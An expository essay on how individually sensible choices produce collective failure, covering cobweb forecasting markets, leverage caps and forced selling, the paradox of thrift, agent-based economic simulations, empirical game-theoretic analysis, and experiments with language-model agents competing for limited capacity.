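Suppose that supply rises by b units for each unit increase in expected price, and that producers' costs rise with the square of output. A forecasting error then reduces profit by b/2 times the error squared. The accurate forecast is worth its cost, C, only if this loss is larger. When the price is steady, the free naive forecast is also correct, so producers gain nothing by buying the accurate one.

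But a steady price may depend on some producers buying it. Let s be the response of supply to the expected price, divided by the response of demand to the actual price. If everyone is naive and the price is 1 above its equilibrium, producers supply too much, and the next price is s below equilibrium. If s is greater than 1, each swing is larger than the last. Producers with accurate forecasts foresee the low price and supply less, which dampens the swing. When a share n of producers buy the forecast, a deviation x becomes

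−x · s(1 − n) / (1 + sn)

in the next period. The price settles only if n is greater than ½(1 − 1/s). The Hogg-Huberman model has the same threshold for the fraction of agents with current information, with the gain g in place of s.

At a steady price, the profits of producers who buy the forecast and those who don't differ only by its cost C, so the share who buy it is n = 1/(1 + e^(βC)). This share shrinks as producers respond more strongly to profit. When s = 2, at least 25% must buy the forecast to keep the price stable, and fewer than 25% do once βC exceeds 1.10. The table shows what happens for s = 2, b = 2, C = 1 and β = 5, starting from a small deviation of 0.10.

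| Period | Price relative to equilibrium | Share buying the forecast | Profit from buying it, compared with naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 1% | −0.91 |
| 2 | +0.38 | 1% | −0.67 |
| 3 | −0.69 | 3% | +0.14 |
| 4 | +0.20 | 67% | −0.22 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 25% | −0.85 |
| 6 | +0.38 | 1% | −0.67 |
| 7 | −0.68 | 3% | +0.12 |
| 8 | +0.21 | 64% | −0.20 |

For three periods hardly anyone buys the forecast, and the price swings grow until the forecast would have earned back its cost. Two thirds of producers then buy it, always one period late, and their buying steadies the price so that the forecast is no longer worth its cost. Later rounds of swings follow the same pattern but differ in size. Brock and Hommes showed that if the market is unstable under naive forecasts and accurate ones are costly, a high intensity of choice leads to chaos. These swings occur without outside news, and without borrowing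 or risk limits that force anyone to sell.

Each producer who buys the forecast makes the price steadier for everyone, including those who don't buy it, just as learners in Rogers' model keep knowledge up to date for copiers. Producers compare only their own profits, so they stop buying the forecast when their purchases help others most.

### What the losses depend on

Whether strong responses to profit do harm depends partly on whose losses count. In the example, producers with β = 1 keep the price steady, and 27% of them buy the forecast, at an average cost of 0.27 per producer. With β = 5, forecasts and forecasting errors cost producers an average of about 0.70 over periods 5 to 20, more than the 0.50 they would pay if they ignored profit and chose by tossing a coin. But if buyers' gains and losses count as well, the average loss at β = 5 is about 0.44, slightly less than with coin tosses.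 On both measures, the moderate response to profit (β = 1) is the best of the three.

Adding a third forecast can also remove the swings. Branch, in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, includes an "adaptive" forecast, which averages past prices. If it is free and puts enough weight on older prices, it can stabilise a market that is unstable with only the two original forecasts. Averaging helps because high and low prices partly cancel. If everyone used the adaptive forecast and s were 2, for example, the price would settle as long as the latest price had a weight below two thirds. But if the adaptive forecast costs sufficiently more than the naive one, the steady price is unstable.

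*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulated value investors, trend followers and noise traders, and found that a strategy's average return depends strongly on how much wealth is invested in each strategy. A strategy that does well in one simulated market may therefore do badly in another where wealth is divided differently among the same strategies.

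The way the market sets prices can determine whether a change of opinion moves the price gradually or abruptly. In the Santa Fe market, forecasts depend on the price that the specialist is about to set. If a is 0.95 in everyone's rule and everyone raises b by 1, the price immediately rises by 6.7, because a higher price raises the forecasts, which raise the price further. If forecasts used only the previous price, the price would rise by 0.9 at first, and the total rise would approach 6.7 over many periods. The *ASM documentation*, a guide to the market's software, describes several kinds of specialist, some of which set a price directly while others adjust it until supply and demand nearly match. Joshi and colleagues tested their game with only one pricing method and said that changes to the model's structure might alter the result.

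With two forecasts and linear supply and demand, the Brock-Hommes market is unstable exactly when s · tanh(βC/2) exceeds 1. Supply must therefore respond more strongly to price than demand does, accurate forecasts must cost something, and producers must respond strongly enough to differences in profit. The Santa Fe market has no such formula. Fast revision causes a loss there only if a trader can gain by revising faster than the others and everyone's faster revision makes the group worse off. In the corrected version, the first condition holds only during the warm-up phase, and the evidence for the second is an increase in volatility that is small until traders revise very often.

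## Caution that raises risk for everyone

Traders in the simulated markets made prices less stable by competing for profit. Rules for limiting losses can also make prices less stable. Many funds and banks reduce their holdings when volatility (the size of recent price movements) increases. This protects a single small fund, because a volatile holding can lose more in a day. But volatility tends to rise when prices fall, so funds that follow the rule sell as prices are falling. Their sales push the price down further and raise measured volatility for everyone who holds the asset, which leads to more selling.

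Danielsson and Shin use "endogenous risk" for risk from shocks that the financial system itself generates or amplifies. One common source is a limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Suppose a bank has 10 units of capital and its value at risk can't exceed its capital. If a bad day costs 5% of its holdings, it can hold 200 units of assets. If volatility then doubles and a bad day costs 10%, it can hold only 100 and has to sell half.

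Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, show that such a limit makes banks act as if they disliked risk even when they care only about expected profit. In their model, banks trade with value investors, who buy more of an asset when its price is low. Outside news alone would give the asset a volatility of 40% a year. The model's formula gives 28% when the two groups are the same size, adjusted for how strict the limit is, because banks with plenty of capital absorb shocks. If losses shrink the banks to a third of the value investors' size, volatility rises to 59%. Otherwise unrelated assets also begin to fall together, since banks short of capital sell all of them.

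### One round with a leverage cap

Leverage is the value of an investor's holdings divided by the investor's own wealth. A fund that buys shares worth 100 with 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money has a leverage of 5. Suppose its lender caps leverage at 5 and the share price falls by 4%. The shares are now worth 96 and the debt is still 80, so the fund's wealth is 16 and its leverage is 6. The lender makes a margin call, which requires the fund to return to the cap. With a wealth of 16, the fund can hold shares worth only 80, so it sells shares worth 16 and repays part of the loan.

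The lender is now safer, because it would take a further price fall of 20% to wipe out the fund's wealth at a leverage of 5, compared with 17% at a leverage of 6. But the sale also lowers the price. The table assumes that the price falls by 1% for every 8 of sales, and that the fund completes each sale before the price moves.

| Round | Price change | Holdings | Debt | Wealth | Leverage | Sale needed |
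|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4% | 96 | 80 | 16 | 6.0 | 16 |
| 2 | −2% | 78.4 | 64 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.8% | 71.4 | 57.6 | 13.8 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 7% and the fund's wealth has dropped from 20 to 13.5. If there is a second, identical fund, both sell in every round, so the price falls by about 14% and each fund ends up with 8.7. The extra loss is an externality, because each lender uses its cap to protect its own loan and ignores what the forced sales do to the other fund.

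A fund at a leverage cap of λ must sell λ − 1 of assets for every 1 that its holdings lose. A fund that doesn't borrow sells nothing, while one with a leverage of 10 sells nine times its loss. In the first round, 3.2 of new capital would restore a leverage of 5 without a sale, but Danielsson and colleagues note that capital is hard to raise quickly in a crisis.

A cap that depends on volatility makes the forced sale larger. If the lender reacts to the first 4% fall by lowering the cap from 5 to 4, the fund can hold only 64 and has to sell 32 instead of 16.

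### Crashes among value investors

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) presents an agent-based model of this process. Its funds all know the asset's true value, which is 1, and buy only when the price is lower. When they don't borrow, these funds steady the market because they buy when others sell.

The model has ten funds, which differ only in how aggressively they respond to a low price. Each period works as follows.

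1. Noise traders, who buy and sell almost at random, change their demand. A weak pull brings the price back towards 1.
2. Each fund multiplies the gap between price and value by its aggression, which ranges from 5 to 50, and by its wealth. The result is the amount it wants to hold. At a price of 0.9, a fund with an aggression of 10 invests exactly its own wealth. At 0.8 it wants to hold twice its wealth, so it borrows from a bank at no interest.
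3. The bank caps every fund's leverage. A fund above the cap must sell.
4. The price settles where total demand equals the fixed supply of shares.
5. Outside investors move money into funds that have done well recently and out of those that have done badly. A fund that loses nearly all its wealth closes, and a new one replaces it 100 periods later.

When the funds could not borrow, price changes closely followed the normal distribution, in which extreme movements are very rare. With a leverage cap of 10, most price changes were smaller, but large falls were much more common. The chance of a fall larger than R was roughly proportional to R^−2.5, so a fall twice as large was only about 5.7 times rarer. The typical exponent for American shares is around 3, which the model matched at a cap of about 7.5.

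The random shocks just before the crashes were ordinary. In calm periods, aggressive funds borrowed more, earned more and attracted more money, so average leverage gradually rose. Once some funds had reached the leverage cap, a dip in the price forced them to sell, and their sales pushed other funds over the cap. All the largest falls occurred when at least one fund was at the cap. Crashes mostly destroyed the aggressive funds, and then leverage began to rise again.

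Thurner and colleagues also tested whether a fund gains by borrowing more than its competitors. They capped nine funds at a leverage of 3 and varied the cap of the tenth from 1 to 10. The tenth fund earned higher returns when its cap was above 3, so competition would push other managers to borrow more too.

### A bank rule that backfires when every lender adopts it

A bank might try to make its loans safer by reducing the cap when prices become volatile. Thurner and colleagues divided the normal cap by 1 + 100σ², where σ² is the variance of the price over the last ten periods. With a normal cap of 10, a standard deviation of 0.03 lowers the cap to 9.2, and a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it to 5.

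When every lender used the adjusted cap, funds defaulted more often for normal caps between 7 and 15, even though the adjusted cap is never higher than the fixed one. At a normal cap of 10, the market was also more volatile and the price was further from the true value. A lower cap is sensible for one fund, but when lenders cut it for all funds at once, the funds have to sell together.

This result depends on the funds having to sell. Thurner and colleagues point out that if a failing fund handed its shares to the bank and the bank kept them, the feedback would disappear. They report that something similar happened when two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and the lender gave up trying to sell because it found so few buyers.

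*Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, 2013) extended the model to compare three lending regimes. The first had only a fixed cap on leverage. The second followed Basle II, an international agreement on bank capital under which permitted leverage falls as volatility rises. In the third, funds had to buy options that fully protected the bank, which cost more in volatile markets. The researchers ran each regime 100 times at caps from 1 to 20.

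Both forms of regulation reduced defaults by the most aggressive fund at low caps but increased them above a cap of about 11. But at every cap, banks lost less under both forms of regulation than under the fixed cap. One likely reason is that regulated funds stayed smaller, so each default involved less money. Whether regulation failed therefore depends on whether the population outcome is the number of bankruptcies or lenders' losses. Poledna and colleagues conclude that banks would prefer full protection and fund managers a high fixed cap, while nobody in the model would choose Basle II.

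The best leverage rule also depends on where the volatility comes from. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) models one bank that borrows and one fund that doesn't. It compares rules by the size of the financial system's large losses at the same average leverage. Cutting leverage in volatile periods worked best when the bank was small, its leverage was low and outside shocks were strong. Under those conditions, the bank's sales hardly move the price, so measured volatility mostly reflects outside events. When the bank was large or highly leveraged, nearly constant leverage was better.

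When roughly calibrated to real data, the model produced a slow rise in prices followed by a crash every 10 to 15 years. The opposite rule, raising leverage when volatility rises, could also destabilise the market, because the bank's purchases then increased both the price and volatility. The risk to the system fell dramatically when the bank moved more slowly towards its target leverage. In the crisis that began in 2007, American securities dealers halved their leverage within a single quarter. Aymanns and colleagues think this probably drove prices down, but they call the evidence anecdotal.

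A newer model supports only part of Thurner and colleagues' explanation. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), higher leverage made extreme price changes more common, lowering the exponent from 6.5 to 2.3 when the price was only weakly tied to the asset's value. But leverage had almost no effect on clustered volatility, the tendency of turbulent periods to persist. Clustering roughly doubled when this tie weakened, even without leverage.

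Regulators sometimes suspend a safety rule to prevent forced sales. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, British regulators suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Danielsson and Shin cite this as a sign that the authorities recognised the danger of forced sales, although rules still tended to treat each institution on its own.

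### Safe portfolios that fail together

Diversification, or spreading money over several assets, can make joint failure more likely even if nobody's sales affect prices. Suppose there are two banks and two independent assets. In a given year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing 12% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its portfolio.

If each bank buys a different asset, each fails in 10% of years, and both fail in 1%. A bank that splits its money evenly between the two assets survives a 12% loss on one, because that costs only 6% of its portfolio. It fails when both assets lose 12% or either loses 80%, which happens in 2.8% of years, and no other split is safer. But if both banks hold this portfolio, they always fail together, so both fail in 2.8% of years instead of 1%.

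| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold both assets |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2.8% |

Diversifying is the best choice for each bank whatever the other does, because a bank's risk doesn't depend on the other's portfolio. It also reduces the average number of failures from 0.2 a year to 0.056. A regulator would prefer the banks to hold different assets only if a joint failure did more than ten times as much damage as a single one. That is possible, because a surviving bank can take over a failed bank's customers, and a joint failure leaves no bank to do so.

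Similar portfolios are more dangerous when sales move prices. In the 1990s the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bought high-yield assets and bet against closely related, safer ones. Each pair looked well protected because the two prices usually moved together. Danielsson and Shin describe how the fund's success attracted imitators, who reduced the profit on each trade. Calm markets also made these traders overconfident, so they increased their leverage, which reduced the profit further. In July 1998, the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed a trading desk that held similar positions. As traders unwound these positions, prices moved against everyone else who held them, which led to margin calls and more sales.

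Danielsson and Shin argue that because so many investors had borrowed to make the same trades, some small shock was almost bound to set off the sales. Another popular trade in 1998 was to borrow yen cheaply and buy dollar assets. When investors rushed to close these positions in October, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days.

### The paradox of thrift

Saving is a cautious choice for a household, but it too can defeat its purpose when everyone does it. The economist John Maynard Keynes made this argument, known as the paradox of thrift, in 1936.

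Suppose businesses invest 20, households spend 80% of their income, and total income equals total spending. Income is then 100, of which households spend 80 and save 20. Now every household decides to save 25% of its income. If investment stays at 20, income falls to 80, where a quarter of it equals 20. Households still save 20 in total, but their income is a fifth lower.

If only one household raised its savings rate, it would save more, because its own spending hardly affects its income. If businesses respond to weak sales by cutting investment to 16, income falls to 64 and total saving falls to 16. The argument assumes that businesses produce only what they can sell. If extra saving led to enough extra investment, income would not fall.

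### Survival rules in a simulated economy

*Individual Optimality and Collective Failure* (Leovonzko, 2026), a single-author working paper, models what happens when households, firms and banks all adopt the rules that best protect them. Its agent-based model contains 10,000 households, 1,000 firms, 10 banks, a government that pays unemployment benefits and a central bank that cannot cut interest rates below zero. Each run covers ten years. Demand falls by 30% on day 500, and the banks lose 40% of their capital on day 1,200.

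In the baseline, agents use simple rules of thumb. Leovonzko then ran a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. The search changed the rules of one type of agent at a time and kept the other two at the baseline. It tested 256 combinations each for households and firms and 64 for banks, running each combination five times. The winning combination had the highest product of survival and welfare. For households, this was average employment multiplied by median wealth. For firms, it was the share still operating multiplied by average profit, with any loss counted as zero. Banks scored well if they kept enough capital and needed no bailouts.

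| Agents | Setting | Baseline | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Savings propensity | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| | Risk aversion | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| | Strength of spending habits | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Speed of lowering wage demands | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Firms | Investment rate | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| | Research spending rate | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| | Capacity use that triggers hiring | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Size of markup changes | 0.02 | 0.01 |
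| Banks | Extra interest for risky borrowers | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| | Willingness to lend | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| | Minimum capital ratio | 8% | 12% |

Most of the new settings are cautious. Households save more, firms invest less in equipment and buildings, and banks lend less. But firms also spend ten times as much on research, which raises productivity. Leovonzko then gave all three types of agent their best settings at once and ran the economy 50 times. The last column of the next table comes from an earlier paper, in which Leovonzko gave agents optimal rules from economic theory.

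| Average result | Baseline | All survival rules | Rules from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 4.60% | 1.60% | 0.43% |
| Firm bankruptcies per year | 0.27% | 4.73% | 2.67% |
| Average firm profit | $4.20 | −$9.21 | not reported |
| Unemployment | 0.24% | 1.29% | 0.92% |
| Credit as a share of GDP | 0.094 | 0.053 | 2.148 |
| Median household wealth | $3,842 | $6,757 | not reported |

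With survival rules, GDP growth was 65% lower than in the baseline, bankruptcies were more than 17 times higher, and the average firm made a loss. If growth were steady, the baseline economy would grow by 57% over ten years, and the economy with survival rules by 17%. GDP growth was lower in 49 of the 50 paired runs, and all 50 had more bankruptcies and lower profits. The rise in unemployment is less certain because the ranges across runs overlap.

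Leovonzko attributes the damage to weak demand. Households spend less, so firms sell less, and banks provide less of the credit that could keep firms in business. The rules from theory caused a different problem, a surge in borrowing and investment. In the cautious economy, firms do worst and total output falls, but households become 76% wealthier, whereas in Keynes's account their attempt to save more achieves nothing.

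The baseline economy is a strange yardstick because its unemployment rate of 0.24% is far below that of any large real economy, yet its interest rates are stuck at zero 80% of the time. Leovonzko also compares the results with Japan in the 1990s, the euro area after 2010 and the United States after 2008. In Japan, the household savings rate rose from about 14% to 17%, and firms cut investment by about 30%. But Japanese banks kept lending to insolvent companies, the opposite of the model's cautious lending. These crises also followed shocks that gave people reasons to save, so they cannot show how much of the damage came from saving itself.

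### Does each rule stay best?

The three meanings of "individually optimal" matter here because Leovonzko found the best rules against a fixed baseline. The best household rule, for example, was best when banks lent freely and firms invested normally. Once households, banks and firms have all changed their rules, none of them faces the conditions under which its rule was tested. Leovonzko acknowledges that the combination is therefore not a Nash equilibrium and leaves the effect of repeated adjustment to future work.

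The published results give some reason to doubt that the firms' rule is a best response. The score counts losses as zero, so firms that lose money on average get the lowest possible score. Average profit was negative in nearly all runs of the cautious economy, so the firms' rule scored close to zero on the measure used to select it. It could still be a best response only if practically every other rule would also lose money. Leovonzko asserts that no firm strategy could have stayed profitable, but did not repeat the search in the new economy to check.

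The search also changed the rule for all households at once, so it found the best common rule for households as a group. A single household might do better with a different rule, for example by spending more while the others save. The paradox of thrift depends on this difference between what is best for one household and what is best for all of them, so the experiment does not test it directly.

Several of the best settings, including the highest savings propensity and the lowest investment rate, lie at the edge of the grid. Leovonzko reports that scores were still rising there and infers that the true optimum may be more extreme and the collective failure worse, which is plausible but untested. A web summary of *Individual Optimality and Collective Failure* describes a different grid and a score that averages its components instead of multiplying them, which makes it harder to know what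 the search maximised.

### Checking for an equilibrium by simulation

A method called empirical game-theoretic analysis can test whether rules remain best after everyone adapts. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, explain that it suits situations too complex to solve with equations. Researchers build the game from simulations, then look for an equilibrium as they would in any other game. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) describes a procedure that repeats these steps:

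1. Choose a few promising strategies for each type of agent.
2. Simulate combinations of these strategies many times and record each agent's average payoff.
3. Use the averages as a payoff table and solve it for equilibria.
4. Look for new strategies that might do better, add them and repeat.

A small invented example illustrates the method. Households and firms can each keep a baseline rule or become cautious. Each cell gives the households' payoff first.

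| | Firms keep the baseline | Firms become cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Households keep the baseline | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| Households become cautious | 12, 6 | 8, 4 |

If only one group becomes cautious, its payoff rises from 10 to 12. If both do, households get 8 and firms get 4, but firms can then raise their payoff to 6 by returning to the baseline. The only equilibrium is therefore cautious households and baseline firms, with payoffs of 12 and 6. If firms instead got 7 when both groups were cautious, neither group would gain by switching back, and mutual caution would be an equilibrium that left both worse off than the baseline. A search that tests caution only against the baseline cannot distinguish these cases, so it could make the first look like a collective failure caused by individually optimal rules.

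For Leovonzko's model, a first check would need only eight combinations, since each of the three types could use its baseline or its survival rule. At 50 runs each, that is 400 runs, compared with 2,880 in the original search. The check would also show how much each group's caution contributes to the damage. Testing every combination in the full grid at five runs each would take about 21 million runs, which is why researchers usually start with a few strategies. To find out whether one household or firm gains by acting differently from its group, they would also have to change the rule for that agent alone.

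The experiments on how often traders revise their forecasts similarly varied one trader's choice for each of several choices by the other traders. Thurner and colleagues did part of this by giving one fund a higher leverage cap, but they did not let funds adapt their strategies to the banks' new lending rule.

A policy can look better or worse once a model lets agents adapt to it. Cheng (2020), in *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation*, used two models of the financial system to study Basel rules, which critics had called counterproductive. When banks could change their strategies in response, the rules largely improved financial stability. In a model of pollution permits, trading made it cheaper to reduce emissions, as regulators intended, but firms also adapted by using the trading to coordinate price increases, so consumers paid more.

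An equilibrium found in this way is only as reliable as the simulated payoffs and the list of strategies. Random variation between runs can make a slightly worse strategy look better, and an omitted strategy might upset the equilibrium. The simulation method also affects the results. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) modelled farmers who share river water in Central Asia. It compared fixed rules, decisions by AI language models and two versions of empirical game-theoretic analysis that used language models. These three kinds of method produced strikingly different collective behaviour, even though the river, crops and fish always followed the same equations.

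## Does greater capability help AI agents that compete for capacity?

Most of the agents so far follow short rules written by a researcher. An AI language model can instead read a description of the situation and reason about what the others might do. A more capable model might share capacity better because it can understand the limit and forecast demand more accurately. But if all the agents run such models, each has to forecast others that are forecasting in much the same way, as at El Farol.

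Two papers from early 2026 conclude that more sophisticated AI agents can overload a shared resource more often. One compares large and small commercial models, and the other adds learning and group formation to a population of very small models.

### Large and small models at the bar

Mori and Johnson put three or four language-model agents into a version of the El Farol problem with a capacity of one or two. They did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each. They told every agent the number of players, the capacity and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, and instructed it to win as often as possible. The scoring was the same as in the hospital ward. Agents could not communicate and were not told that the others were language models. The instructions also gave most agents a personality, such as cautious or optimistic.

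The comparison is with the independent-choice baseline. With three agents and a capacity of one, each agent goes with probability C/N = 1/3, and an overload occurs when two or three go:

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 = 25.9%

Four agents share a resource with capacity for two, and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to try to use it. Exactly three agents try in four of the 16 equally likely outcomes, and all four try in one, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

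In this second setting, the larger models overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

Mori and Johnson caution that they did not fully control this comparison, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness to their choices. They give no confidence intervals. In their runs with three larger-model agents of the same personality competing for one place, the overload rate was 25% for cautious agents, 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents who expected trends to continue and 89% for optimists. Changing the sentence or two of instructions that set the agents' personality could therefore change the overload rate by 64 percentage points, more than three times the gap between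 large and small models. A slightly different mix of personalities might explain the whole gap.

The size labels are also only a rough guide to capability. The version of GPT-4 Turbo in the "large" group dates from April 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the "small" group, is about a year newer and probably more capable.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the headline overload rate of 72.5%. Mori and Johnson statistically sorted all 154 agents into three behavioural types, which they call tribes, although the agents did not form groups themselves. They classed 19 of 20 agents from large-model runs with four players as "aggressive", a type whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so at a rate of 72.5% the average agent would take part in one in at least 54% of rounds. Either those 20 agents come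 from different runs or one of the figures is wrong.

### Too many requests or synchronised ones

Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models do worse because their choices are more correlated, but judging by their figures, the simpler problem is that the agents went too often. With four agents and a capacity of two, overload requires at least three agents to go, so overload in 72.5% of rounds means that average demand was at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2. If average demand had equalled capacity, even the worst possible correlation could not have pushed the overload rate above 67%, which is the rate if three agents go in two thirds of rounds and none go in the rest.

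The groups with a shared personality also showed little synchrony. Mori and Johnson used the correlations between agents' choices to calculate how many independent agents each group of three was equivalent to. The AI groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 out of 3, slightly higher than the 2.80 for three agents tossing coins. They warn that a high score doesn't mean the agents behaved differently. Optimists who go nearly every time behave almost identically, but can still score high because their rare absences need not coincide. In the terms used for Pigou's roads and the hospital ward, the optimists' loss comes from a wrong average, with little fluctuation around it.

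Self-interest accounts for some of the excess demand because, as in the hospital ward, the scoring rewards going more often than C/N. With four agents and a capacity of two, going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying home wins only if all three go. When every agent goes with the same probability q, the two choices are equally good if

(1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)² = q³

The Nash equilibrium is q = 0.65, at which the bar overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, slightly less often than the equilibrium predicts but far more often than the 31.25% baseline.

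The larger models were also above the equilibrium. If they chose independently, an overload rate of 72.5% would mean each went about 74% of the time. An agent in that population would win 41% of rounds by always staying home and 17% by always going. Each agent would then win more often by going less, so the larger models' behaviour would not be a case of individually optimal choices harming the group.

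### Johnson's five levels

The seven agents in Johnson's hospital-ward experiment used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with between 124 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). These models are small enough to run on a device without an internet connection. They received no instructions and did not reason in words. In the versions with different models, each round worked as follows.

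1. Each model reads the numbers of agents that transmitted in up to ten recent rounds, written as a string of digits, and assigns a probability to each possible next digit.
2. A separate program adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The total, P, is the model's forecast of the chance that demand will fit within capacity.
3. The program adjusts P for the agent's disposition, p, which is 1 for an agent that always follows its model's forecast and 0 for one that always does the opposite.
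4. The agent transmits with the resulting probability.

The formula in step 3 is

p_eff = p·P + (1 − p)(1 − P)

Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that demand will fit within capacity. An agent with p = 0.83 transmits with probability 0.83 × 0.3 + 0.17 × 0.7, or 37%, while an agent with p = 0.17 transmits with probability 63%. This resembles the 1999 version of the minority game in which agents learned to follow or reject the last pattern, except that a language model replaces the shared record.

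Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Disposition adapts to results | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, reduced to a coin toss with probability C/N | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Adaptation changes only p, not the models themselves. At level 5, an agent also develops loyalty to a group with a similar disposition and leaves it if the group does badly. Johnson simulated levels 3 to 5 with 20 random starting points at each capacity from one to six, running each simulation for 500 rounds and discarding the first 50. The results for levels 1 and 2 come from calculation.

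When capacity was below four, level 1 had the lowest overload rate and level 2 the highest. At capacities of four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload rate was close to zero once capacity exceeded about 60% of the population. The curves for all five levels crossed near a capacity ratio of C/N = 0.5, and the crossover was similar with populations of 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that the capacity ratio, which operators can know in advance, determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

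None of the five levels uses a more capable language model than the others. The experiment tests how adding variety, adaptation and group formation affects a population of weak models, so it doesn't show whether stronger models coordinate better or worse.

### Why the curves cross at half

At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Johnson measures how far groups can make demand swing by adding the squares of their sizes. A split of 3+3+1 gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 25 for 3+4, 37 for 6+1 and 49 for a single herd of seven. If each group acts together on its own fair coin toss, the variance of demand is a quarter of this sum. Demand therefore swings less with these groups than with a single herd, but seven separate agents would have a sum of only 7.

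The sum of squares assumes that the groups decide independently. If the two groups of three always make opposite choices, they cancel like a crowd and an anticrowd in the minority game, and the sum falls to (3 − 3)² + 1² = 1. Demand is then always three or four. This fits Johnson's finding that average demand at level 5 stayed around three or four instead of rising with capacity.

The starting dispositions help explain why demand stays there. They are evenly spaced from 1 to 0, so each agent with disposition p is paired with one at 1 − p, except the middle agent. If all the models make the same forecast, the transmission probabilities in each pair add to 1, as 37% and 63% do in the example. The middle agent transmits half the time. Expected demand is therefore 3.5, whatever the forecast or capacity. In practice, the models' forecasts differ and the dispositions adapt, but a 3+3+1 split preserves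 this balance.

A population whose demand is about half its size will overload often when capacity is below half and seldom when capacity is above half, even if the agents have no intelligence. The table shows this for seven agents. In the first two results columns, the agents decide by independent coin tosses. In the last, two groups of three always make opposite choices and the seventh agent tosses a fair coin.

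| Capacity | Overload, coins with probability C/N | Overload, fair coins | Overload, opposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 0% |

Fair coins also cross the C/N coins at a ratio of exactly one half, where the two rules are the same. The crossover therefore doesn't require language models, learning or groups. It appears whenever one population adjusts its average demand to capacity and the other keeps demand near half. Groups can reduce overload near the crossover. At a capacity of four, fair coins overload the channel in 23% of rounds, while perfectly opposed groups never do.

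Level 1 has this advantage under scarcity because its coin is already set to the right probability, C/N. Setting it requires knowing both the capacity, C, and the number of agents, N, which agents at the other levels are never given. At those levels, the surrounding program uses C to interpret each model's forecast, but nothing adjusts average demand to C/N. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of sophistication with the effect of information.

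This matters for Johnson's practical advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical, cheap software. If each car tried to charge with probability 2/7, the stations would overload in 32% of rounds. If three more cars arrived and nobody updated the software, that would rise to 58%. Changing the probability to 2/10 would bring it back to 32%, but this requires keeping count of the cars.

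The effect of group formation also depended on capacity. With 15 agents, adding groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports a similar result at a ratio of 0.7. When ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, played the El Farol game, their total payoff tended to fall as each agent saw more of the others' past choices. The two experiments share little beyond the basic game, and neither compares stronger with weaker models.

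### Winning by staying away

When capacity was one, level-5 agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, although the channel overloaded in 91.5%. Most of the individual success that Johnson contrasts with this collective failure came from holding back while others overloaded the channel. An agent that transmits can win only when there is no overload, which was the case in 8.5% of rounds, so these agents must have won at least 75.7% of rounds by holding back.

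The formula for p_eff explains which agents transmitted and which held back. If recent demand has been three or four, a reasonable model assigns a low probability to demand falling to one, so P is low. Agents that follow the forecast hold back, and those that reject it transmit together and fail. In the hospital ward, the winning monitors would be ones that hardly ever delivered a patient's data, because the scoring rule gives the same point for avoiding a crowded channel as for sending a message.

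Overload rates can also mislead, because they count an overload the same whether two devices transmit or seven. On a channel that carries one message per round, a shared coin with probability 1/7 causes fewer overloads than separate coins, as shown earlier. But demand exceeds capacity by an average of 0.86 messages per round with the shared coin and 0.34 with separate coins. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether larger overloads do more harm.

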